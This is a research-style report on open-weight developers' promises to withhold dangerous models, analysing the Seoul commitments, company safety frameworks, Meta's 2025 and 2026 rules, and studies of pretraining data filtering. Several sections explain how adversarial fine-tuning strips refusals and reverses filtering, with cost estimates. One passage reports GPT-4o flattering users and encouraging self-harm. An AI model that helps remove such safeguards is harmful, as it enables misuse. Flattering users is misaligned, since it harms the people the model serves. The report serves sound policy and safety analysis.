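# Conditional Commitments by Open-Weight AI Developers to Withhold Models Above Risk Thresholds

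## Open weights and the form of a conditional commitment

An AI language model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and they then encode its knowledge and abilities. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, as with ChatGPT and Claude. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Models published this way, such as Meta's Llama and those from DeepSeek, are called open-weight models.

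Several companies that publish weights have promised in writing to withhold a model if it proves too dangerous. Some did so at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few have since written more detailed rules. Under these conditional commitments, a developer may publish a model unless a stated condition holds, in which case it must withhold or delay the model. The wording of the condition matters a great deal because developers can't take back a published model.

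### What a developer gives up on release

A company that runs its own service can see what users ask, filter questions and answers, close accounts, and replace a model that turns out badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which users were downloading more than three million times a month. It could stop offering the file, but existing copies would keep working.

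The developer also can no longer monitor use, because the model runs on the user's own machine. A filter shipped with the weights is a separate program that the user can leave off. Refusals are part of the model, but further training removes them. Most users don't need to do this training themselves, because versions without refusals are free to download from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as the forum explainer *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* points out. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

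The same freedom has benefits. DeepSeek's R1 model let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier, and open weights give start-ups and schools access to tools they could not build themselves. A blanket refusal to publish would lose these benefits. A developer that makes a conditional commitment aims to keep them by withholding only models whose dangers outweigh their benefits.

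### Judging a model as an adversary could change it

Developers usually set out their rules on severe risks in a document called a safety framework. Its core is a set of risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the framework requires some action. Many thresholds concern uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to carry out a harmful task beyond what they could do with the resources they already have. For example, a novice gets little uplift from a model that repeats what a search engine would have shown.

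A mitigation is a measure that lowers a model's risk, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, or monitoring its use. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied its mitigations. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the risk from existing tools, including other published models. A model may have a high residual risk but a low marginal risk if something equally dangerous is already on the internet.

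A developer can still launch a closed model that reaches a risk threshold. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites two cases. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI chose to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Both companies still offered the products to customers, with safeguards that they operate themselves and can repair.

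An open-weight developer cannot count on safeguards when it assesses a model's risk, because the first competent adversary will remove them. It has to assess the most dangerous version that someone could make from the published weights. Developers estimate this through adversarial fine-tuning, in which they train the model further to strip its safeguards or raise its harmful capability, and then measure what it can do. OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss.

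Even diligent testing of this kind cannot rule out a successful attack, because a failed attack shows only that this attack failed. O'Brien and colleagues say their own experiments give a lower bound on the worst case. The problem grows with time, because a developer tests before release with the methods of the time, while the weights remain available to people with later methods and cheaper hardware. The owner of a closed model, by contrast, can still act if the model fails a later test.

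### The seven parts of a commitment

The following clause is invented, but it has the parts that a real one needs.

> Before publishing the weights of any general-purpose model, the Company will test whether a skilled adversary could modify the model to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, beyond what existing public tools provide. If so, and if no mitigation lowers the risk to an acceptable level, the Company will withhold the weights. The Chief Executive decides. The Company may depart from this rule if a competitor has already published a comparable model.

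| Part | What it settles | In the invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models the promise covers | Any general-purpose model, before publication of its weights |
| Trigger | The finding that sets the rule in motion | Substantial help to a novice in making a biological weapon, after modification |
| Baseline of comparison | What the developer measures the help against | Existing public tools |
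| Mitigation test | Whether safeguards can rescue the release | Risk falls to "an acceptable level" |
| Consequence | What the developer must then do | Withhold the weights |
| Decision-maker | Who applies the rule | The Chief Executive |
| Exceptions | When the developer may depart from it | A competitor has published a comparable model |

Small changes to any of the commitment's terms can make it meaningless. If the trigger did not mention a skilled adversary, the Company could test only the version of its model trained to refuse harmful requests, find that it refuses, and publish it. The commitment's scope is also narrower than it looks, since it does not cover specialised models for designing proteins.

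The baseline is harder to get right. "Existing public tools" include every model that anyone has released so far, so each release raises the baseline for the next. OpenAI's reasoning for releasing gpt-oss was that it was not substantially more dangerous than other available models. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard is "a moving target". A developer could instead fix the baseline at, say, what a person can do with a search engine and no AI model. Whether it should is disputed, since withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is easy to get.

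The invented exception makes the problem worse, because two companies with the same clause would each be free to publish as soon as the other did, and the less careful one would set the standard for both. An executive responsible for the company's commercial success would also make the decision. This is close to current practice. Özcan and colleagues observe that release depends solely on the developer's judgment, with no shared standard.

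If a model exceeds the threshold, the developer has options between publishing the weights and withholding them. It can first offer the model through its own service and watch how people use it, which Casper and colleagues discuss as staged deployment. A commitment to "delay" release may permit this, but a commitment to "withhold" the model leaves the duration unspecified.

Under the invented clause, once a model has reached the trigger, the mitigation test alone determines whether the developer withholds it. That test makes sense only if some mitigation can keep working when a person who has the weights tries to remove it.

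### Deep Ignorance

Before 2025, safeguards for open-weight models held up poorly against fine-tuning, which updates the weights in small steps, each on a batch of text. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps or fewer consistently undid the existing techniques. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights. Unlearning methods, which try to erase knowledge after training, mostly turned out to be shallow too.

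*Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025 by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried instead to keep knowledge of dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, out of models from the start. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The team trained one model on the unfiltered text and removed documents on dual-use biology for the others, using a blocklist of terms drawn from 24,453 specialist documents. The stricter filter discarded every document that the blocklist caught, 8.42 per cent of those in the main training phase. A milder filter applied the same rule in that phase, but in the final phase a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1 per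 cent of the computation used for training.

The team measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public four-way multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models scored about the same as chance. They showed no loss of general knowledge or reasoning.

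The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the biology text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly weakened circuit-breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of those subjects.

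Filtering does not help when the user supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models answered questions well when given the abstract of a relevant paper. Circuit-breaking helped against this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the text could also read it without the model, so the uplift is probably small. That is a fair answer when the task is to look up a fact, but it is less convincing for a stronger model that can use the text to plan and troubleshoot.

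O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge other limits to their study. The models handle only text and were not trained to follow instructions. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio, so none of the models is competitive with other open models of its size. The knowledge tested is a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In discussing whether the models' resistance is enough, the team also concedes that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", because anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands at little extra cost. They hope that the scarcity of good training text will be an obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly hazardous material may be even harder to assemble.

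### What it costs to undo a filter

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), some of whom are also at the UK AI Security Institute, estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one run of that attack takes about ten hours on a single H200 chip, or $50, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has the data and that the 10,000 steps are enough to restore what filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues judge the safeguard less harshly, presenting those steps as an attack that their models resisted.

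Their own experiment used models that read protein sequences instead of English. Developers usually publish such models openly. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but left the rest of their performance largely intact. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the lost ability, at a cost of $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. Most of the sequences are public, so data scarcity offered no protection.

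Much larger models might, however, be much harder to restore. Recovery took at most 4.6 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations) at 650 million parameters and between 14 and 24 at 3 billion. But Maiwald and colleagues tested one architecture, with a single training run for each model. Gpt-oss-120b is also more than ten times the size of the largest model in any of these studies, the 6.9-billion-parameter one in *Deep Ignorance*.

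Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove knowledge more thoroughly by filtering single tokens out of the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. This figure describes the model as released, and the advantage was smaller when the model was fine-tuned to restore the medical knowledge. Token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning text to undo as a standard unlearning method, while document filtering, the technique used in *Deep Ignorance*, took only 1.5 times as much.

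Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression, pushing the model away from medical text at regular intervals during training. At about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This 20-fold difference is large and grew with model size, but two million tokens is only about the length of twenty books.

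*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with detachable parts, each of which stores what the model learns about one sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. A developer could publish the model without its virology part and keep the full version for vetted users. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, this worked nearly as well as filtering the training data and resisted a small fine-tuning attack nearly as well. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with substantially more data or computation would recover some of the removed knowledge, as with filtered models.

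This is consistent with Casper and colleagues' general conclusion that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the work onerous. Filtering also doesn't suit every danger. It has worked best on whole fields of science and less well on niche topics or tendencies such as toxic language, and Casper and colleagues cite a finding that one form of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. It is still unclear whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, which draw on much the same knowledge.

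"Release with mitigations" can therefore offer some protection for open weights, but less than for a closed service. Refusals, external filters and monitoring should count for almost nothing in the mitigation test, since a user can remove them with little or no effort. Filtered training data can count for something, provided the developer states how much computation, text and skill an attacker would need to reverse the filtering. If a clause promises "an acceptable level" of risk without specifying these resources, the company can assume a weak attacker.

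## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set its own limits on severe risk and to publish them in a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each also promised not to deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those limits. The commitments are voluntary, and the same terms apply to developers of open and closed models.

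### How the governments obtained the commitments

The Seoul summit followed one at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where four large developers had voluntarily agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

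The Seoul commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, dates Anthropic's framework to September 2023, OpenAI's to December 2023 and Google DeepMind's to 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement. These three companies had therefore already published the kind of framework the commitments required, while the other thirteen signatories, including most of those that publish weights, still had to write one.

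The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the first sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, Naver is South Korean, Mistral is French, and Zhipu is the only Chinese company of the sixteen.

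Four more companies joined just before the French summit. The UK Government updated its official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025 to add organisations to the list. The news service MLex (2025) named them that day as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two of the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models, had not signed by November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025).

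### Paragraphs I to IV

The commitments consist of eight numbered paragraphs, with an introduction and a few definitions. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces them in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first four paragraphs contain the promise to withhold a model, and the rest cover internal responsibilities and openness to outsiders.

Under paragraph I, a company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, the context in which it deploys the model, and how well its mitigations reduce the risks of "foreseeable use and misuse". For an open-weight model, foreseeable misuse ought to include fine-tuning that removes refusals. But the paragraph does not mention modified models, so a company could test only the version it plans to publish.

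Under paragraph II, the company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It explains how it chose them, gives examples of situations it would find intolerable, and monitors how close its models are to breaching the thresholds. It takes advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. A threshold can be based on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model is deployed. It should be possible to tell whether a model has breached the threshold.

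In Paragraph III, companies commit to explaining how they will choose and apply mitigations, such as changing how a system behaves and implementing "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Neither does much to reduce the risks of a model whose weights are public.

In Paragraph IV, companies promise to continue developing and deploying a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". They also promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds.

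The governments' announcement emphasized the extreme case, but the ordinary rule matters more for open weights. Suppose a company has a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and the company's threshold rules this out. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it may be able to bring the residual risk below the threshold by filtering answers and checking who its customers are. It cannot apply these safeguards to published weights. If the safeguards are enough on its own servers, the extreme case does not arise and the company can sell access to the model, but the ordinary rule still prevents it from publishing the weights.

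### What the text leaves open

| Part of a commitment | In the Seoul text |
|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones |
| Trigger | A threshold that each company sets for itself |
| Baseline of comparison | None |
| Mitigation test | The company judges whether residual risk stays below its threshold |
| Consequence | No further development or deployment while residual risk exceeds the threshold; in the extreme, none at all |
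| Decision-maker | Whoever the company gives the responsibility to |
| Exceptions | None listed, but companies may change their approach if they explain why in public |

Because every company sets its own thresholds, two signatories could test the same model, get the same results and reach opposite decisions without either breaking its promise. To narrow this gap, 27 countries and the European Union agreed on 22 May to develop proposals for shared thresholds, as the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* reported. They named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state groups to acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. Two years later, companies were still setting thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

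Without a baseline, companies can judge a model's risk against whatever their competitors have released. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies do this and warned that it could lower standards across the industry. Özcan and colleagues criticised the same shifting comparison in OpenAI's reasoning on gpt-oss.

The restriction to frontier models especially benefits open-weight developers. The commitments cover a model only if it matches or exceeds "the most advanced models", and the best models keep improving. A company could withhold a dangerous model while it is at the frontier, then publish it a year later without breaking the commitments because newer models have overtaken it, even though it would be just as able to help someone make a weapon. A company can also narrow the scope in its own framework.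 In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with a file of the same version number that, as Zhu found, no longer covered models that only match the frontier.

The commitments also leave unclear how much a company may change them. The signatories write that their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" may evolve, provided they give the public their reasons. On a strict reading, a company may revise its tests and thresholds but must always be ready to withhold a model. On a looser reading, the promise to withhold, in paragraph IV, is itself one of the approaches, and a company may drop it after explaining why. The strict reading fits the purpose better, because a promise gives others little assurance if the company can cancel it by announcement.

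### Does "deploy" include publishing weights?

Paragraph IV restrains an open-weight developer only if publishing weights counts as deploying a model. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments define "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy". They mention weights twice, in the introduction and in paragraph III, both times as something to secure. The phrase "unreleased model weights" shows that the drafters knew companies release some weights, but they wrote no rule for releasing them.

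A company that wanted to publish a risky model could argue that deploying means running a model for users. On this reading, the people who download a model's weights deploy it, not the developer that put them online. The commitments' examples of mitigations fit this reading quite well, because a company can keep adjusting a system's behaviour only while it runs the system.

The evidence for the broader reading is stronger. The commitments apply to deploying "a model or system", so a company can deploy a model without building a product around it. When the summit closed, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, described the companies' task as "establishing thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". Her remark is not part of the commitments, but she spoke for one of the two governments that had obtained them. According to Zhu, Meta's first framework listed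 "closed deployment" as one type of release, so at least one large open-weight developer did not treat deployment and release as separate.

The list of signatories also supports the broader reading. In the governments' announcement, Nick Clegg of Meta promoted Llama 3 as an open-source model, and Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute called her organisation "committed to open source its large language models". The institute's signature would mean very little if publishing weights did not count as deployment. The two statements also suggest that neither organisation expected the commitments to hinder open release.

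On balance, a signatory that published weights after finding that the residual risk exceeded its threshold would break paragraph IV. But a company could avoid making that finding by assessing a model as part of its own service, with filters and monitoring, and relying on the same assessment when it publishes the weights months later. Paragraph I weighs against relying on the earlier assessment, because the context of deployment has changed, but it does not expressly require a second one. A separate rule for weights could have required a second assessment, including a test after adversarial fine-tuning.

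### Who published a framework

By the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, nine of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to Zhu's dates. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the Seoul summit. Naver followed in June 2024 and Magic in July, seven months before it signed the commitments. Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the week before the Paris summit.

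xAI put out a draft on the opening day and did not finish it until August. Cohere's framework seems to date from 11 February, a day after the deadline. Nvidia's came on 17 February, though Nvidia had signed only ten days earlier.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reviewed the sixteen original signatories that month and judged that ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. The ten included Meta and xAI, even though both had published a document. No company got a grade above B-, and six got an F.

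In March 2025, METR (2025), a non-profit that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI models, counted twelve frameworks. In September 2026, more than a year and a half after the deadline, Zhu counted twelve from the same companies and none from the eight other signatories.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker of these documents, lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM has only summarised its existing governance practices. Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices, which METR does not count among the frontier policies. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also counted eight signatories without a framework, including all three Chinese ones.

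Sources conflict on whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute listed its framework as published in November 2025, when METR's tracker had none. The institute's later *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework at Zhipu and urged Mistral to publish one as well.

Most of the signatories that have not published a framework release model weights, so the commitments have produced the least among the companies most relevant to open release. Without a framework, a company has no public thresholds, and outsiders cannot tell when paragraph IV should apply to it.

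### What the published frameworks commit companies to

The twelve frameworks vary considerably and are mostly vague. Stelling and colleagues scored them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria are demanding for such a young industry. They also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it adopted the best practice already in use for each criterion.

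In that assessment, every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them, although under the Seoul commitments it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Most companies also kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider", and left unclear who had the final say.

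Companies have made wide use of their freedom to revise their frameworks. Zhu compared successive versions, commitment by commitment, and recorded changes to matters such as scope, thresholds and consequences. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, three-quarters weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies published some explanation for eight revisions, but readers could not work out 64 per cent of the important changes from those explanations. The figure falls to 30 per cent if mentioning the general topic of a change is counted as enough. xAI revised its framework four times and explained none of the revisions, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to give reasons.

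Zhu's percentages depend on judgments about which changes are important and what counts as announcing them. Language models helped with the coding and checked it, but no second person coded the changes independently. The codings differed mainly on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. They agreed much more closely that most changes weakened a commitment.

Some revisions change the promise to withhold models. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. For example, one promise to delay in Anthropic's current framework applies only when Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Paragraph IV of the commitments makes no exception for a company whose competitors don't pause.

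### Other signatories that publish weights

Besides Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and the Chinese signatories, eight signatories publish model weights. Six of them have a framework. IBM and the Technology Innovation Institute do not, so they have not publicly stated a threshold above which they would withhold weights.

| Signatory | Framework | Recorded terms and changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | February 2025 | No new version by September 2026 |
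| xAI | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | Replaced a numerical test for deployment with general criteria in June 2026 |
| Microsoft | February 2025, revised February 2026 | Now reviews the framework at least every twelve months instead of every six |
| Cohere | February 2025 | Lowest score of the twelve in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues |
| G42 | February 2025 | Mentions a senior risk role but does not describe it in detail |
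| IBM | None | Has summarised its existing governance practices |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | Stated a commitment to open-source its language models when it signed |
| Naver | June 2024, revised July 2026 | Replaced regular evaluations with assessments before and after launch |

None of the terms in the table is a rule on publishing weights. Where a framework has no such rule, an open release falls under the general promise in paragraph IV, where the meaning of "deploy" is uncertain.

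Naver originally aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. It now evaluates them before launch and again afterwards. A general rule like this may suit open weights badly, because if an evaluation after launch found a danger in published weights, Naver could only warn people.

At xAI, even the link between a threshold and a decision is weak. Until June 2026, its deployment criteria required a model to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connected a breach of a threshold to a decision on deployment. At the end of that month, xAI replaced the number with a promise to apply acceptance criteria to each risk it identifies, "incorporating a margin of security".

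## Meta's written rule and its revision in 2026

Meta published its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025 (Meta, 2025). The framework set three risk levels for Meta's most advanced models, each with its own action: "stop development" at the critical level, "do not release" at the high level and "release" at the moderate level.

On 7 April 2026, Meta renamed the document and rewrote all three actions. It may now deploy a model at the high level "with mitigations". The original version already gave Meta ways to release a high-risk model, and the new version covers more models, so the revision is not as clear a retreat as the labels suggest.

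### From catastrophic outcomes to risk levels

Meta started from the disasters it wanted to prevent and worked back to a model's abilities. It listed six catastrophic outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons. To be listed, an outcome had to be plausible, devastating, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It also had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it with existing tools. Meta changed this comparison in 2026.

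For each outcome, Meta wrote one or two threat scenarios describing how someone might cause it, and listed the abilities a model would need to help. One outcome was the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with little or moderate skill. In one scenario for this outcome, a small group of such people learns enough to carry out complex laboratory work. To help them, a model would need, among other abilities, doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant specialty and skill at explaining technical material to non-experts. Meta did not publish the detailed steps of any scenario, citing the need to balance transparency and security.

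A model's level depended on how much it would help someone carry out a scenario. A model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" the scenario and no mitigation could deal with that risk in the planned form of release. Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor", without which the scenario would not occur. A model was high if it gave "significant uplift", meaning significantly better performance on the key tasks, but did not enable a whole scenario. Any other model was moderate.

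If a model halves the time a skilled team needs to develop a weapon, it provides significant uplift but doesn't uniquely enable the weapon, since the team would have finished without it. Meta's test was whether the scenario would occur without "this particular model", and it would if a competitor's model could do the same job. Taken literally, the test means that only the first company to build such a model could ever reach the critical level, though Meta probably didn't intend that.

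The high level had a milder form of the same weakness. Meta defined an uplift study as an experiment comparing people who have the new model with people who have only existing resources. Those resources included "existing AI models", so the baseline would rise with each new release.

Meta set no numerical thresholds. It explained in two footnotes that evaluation science was not yet advanced enough to provide definitive metrics for uplift, or a fixed set of scores showing when a model had the necessary abilities. Experts would instead deliberate, and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment. A leadership team, whose members Meta did not name, would then approve the release or ask for more tests or mitigations. An outsider with every test result therefore could not have determined a model's risk level.

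### Ways past "do not release"

In its table of levels, Meta paired the label "do not release" with an instruction to reduce the risk to moderate through mitigations. Since Meta could release a moderate-risk model, the label in effect barred release only until the risk was reduced. In its account of testing, Meta wrote that it "will not release the frontier AI externally" if the model's risk is high, and mentioned no exception. This is more plausibly a ban until the risk is mitigated than an outright ban, because the table and Meta's general statement that thresholds may restrict release "until risks can be mitigated" both allow release after mitigation.

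The word "externally" could also have created a loophole. Meta recognised three forms of release: closed deployment inside the company or in its own products, limited release to trusted partners, and full release for anyone to download. It described only limited and full release as external. Under the sentence containing "externally" alone, Meta could have put a high-risk model into WhatsApp while keeping the weights private. The table ruled this out by restricting access to a core research team.

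Meta's examples of mitigations were fine-tuning, misuse filtering, sanctions and location checks, and staged release. Few of these would have reduced a high-risk model's risk enough to allow an open release. Fine-tuning and filters offer little protection once the weights are public. Location checks can limit who downloads the model from Meta but not who copies it afterwards, and staged release gives others time to prepare but doesn't make the model safer. An honest assessment would therefore have kept most high-risk models unpublished, provided that Meta considered how an adversary could modify each model. Meta promised to account for tools and software that an attacker might add to the model, but it did not mention attackers who fine-tune it.

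Below the critical level, Meta would also weigh a model's benefits against its risks. It gave no rule for doing so and acknowledged that measuring benefits involves subjective judgment.

The critical level had its own way out. Meta reasoned that a threat scenario covers only one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so a model that enables the scenario may still not enable the catastrophe. If a model appeared to reach the critical level, Meta would take these steps:

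1. Pause development and reduce the risk to moderate as far as possible.
2. Look for other barriers on the path to the catastrophe.
3. If there are any, add them to the framework as new threat scenarios and assess the model again.
4. If there are none, keep looking for mitigations and leave the model undeveloped until it has adequate ones.

At the third step, Meta could move the model down from critical to high without changing it. For example, Meta might find that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, but conclude that spreading the pathogen remained too difficult and that the model didn't help with that. Meta would then treat spreading the pathogen as a new scenario and rate the model high.

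The idea behind this is sound, since a catastrophe requires every step to succeed. But Meta would be changing its threshold after seeing the result, with an expensive model on hold, and nobody outside the company had to agree. The reclassification would let Meta resume development but not publish the weights, because "do not release" still applied at the high level.

The rule applied only to frontier models, which Meta defined in two ways. The framework's introduction included models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but its appendix included only those that "exceed" them. A Llama model that matched the most advanced models would therefore have been subject to the rule under the introduction but exempt under the appendix. A model slightly behind them would have been exempt under both definitions, however dangerous it was. The replacement file of March 2025 resolved the conflict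 by adopting the narrower definition.

### The April 2026 text

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is a second version and ends with a log of the changes. It includes new actions, new triggers, and new rules on who may handle the model.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: trigger | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and no mitigation deals with the risk in the planned form of release | The same test for deployment; or continued development "could substantially contribute" to a scenario |
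| Critical: action | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" |
| Critical: access | A small number of experts | Heightened controls, overseen by named officers |
| High: trigger | "Significant uplift" towards a scenario, without enabling any | Deployment "could substantially contribute" to a scenario |
| High: action | "Do not release"; reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations", once they reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
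| High: access | A core research team | Heightened controls |
| Lowest: trigger | No significant uplift | No substantial contribution |
| Lowest: action | "Release" | "Deploy" |

In the log, Meta overstates the change by describing "substantially contribute to" as replacing "uniquely enable" as the primary standard for the high and critical levels. In 2025, a model could already count as high by providing significant uplift, without uniquely enabling anything. At the critical level, "uniquely enable" is still the test for deployment. The lower standard applies there only to a new case, where a model is dangerous while Meta is still developing it, for instance because someone might steal the weights.

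Meta seems to have lowered the threshold for the high level, though by less than a reader would infer from the log. A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, which sounds like less than significant uplift. Meta also now asks whether a model "could" contribute, rather than whether it "provides" uplift, as in 2025, so doubtful cases should more often count as high. Meta gives no measure for either substantial contribution or significant uplift, and it could apply both in the same way.

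The changes to the threat scenarios are easier to judge. In 2025, the first hacking scenario was a fully automated break-in at an organisation with every software patch installed and state-of-the-art protection. Now the target needs only security typical of its kind, so an attack on a hospital with ordinary defences could count, and the model need not automate the whole attack. A scam scenario that required automation from start to finish now requires significantly larger scale. In biology, Meta replaced a scenario about laboratory protocols with one about making low-impact attacks more harmful. The first two hacking outcomes, however, are narrower than before. They now require large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, while in 2025 the successful break-in or exploit was enough.

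Meta also added a third risk area, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. Meta lists nuclear and radiological weapons and AI control of physical machines as emerging risks but sets no thresholds for them.

The 2026 revision has a much wider scope. A new model now counts as frontier if it is reasonably likely to be more capable in one of the risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. It also counts if it is at least as advanced as a model that Meta previously found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without mitigations, or if it is trained with at least 10^26 operations. The second criterion keeps new models with a known dangerous ability in scope even after the frontier has moved past them, which the Seoul commitments do not.

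The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk have replaced the anonymous leadership team, and they assign a model's risk level before mitigations. In one passage, Meta lets either of them approve deployment, but in another it requires the approval of the Chief AI Officer, who supervises the Director. Meta is developing a way for employees to report breaches of the framework confidentially, with protection against retaliation. Those reports would go to an internal governance team and to the same two officers, who may have made the decision being reported. The board has general oversight of compliance, and no outside body has to approve a release.

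Meta now promises a preparedness report for each closed or open release of a frontier model, with test results, mitigations and the reasons for the decision. It also promises to update the report if a change in circumstances, such as a move from closed deployment to open release, materially alters the assessment. The Seoul text does not expressly require such updates. But Meta promises to publish reports only "in a timely manner" in connection with a deployment. This may mean after the release, when it is too late to withdraw published weights.

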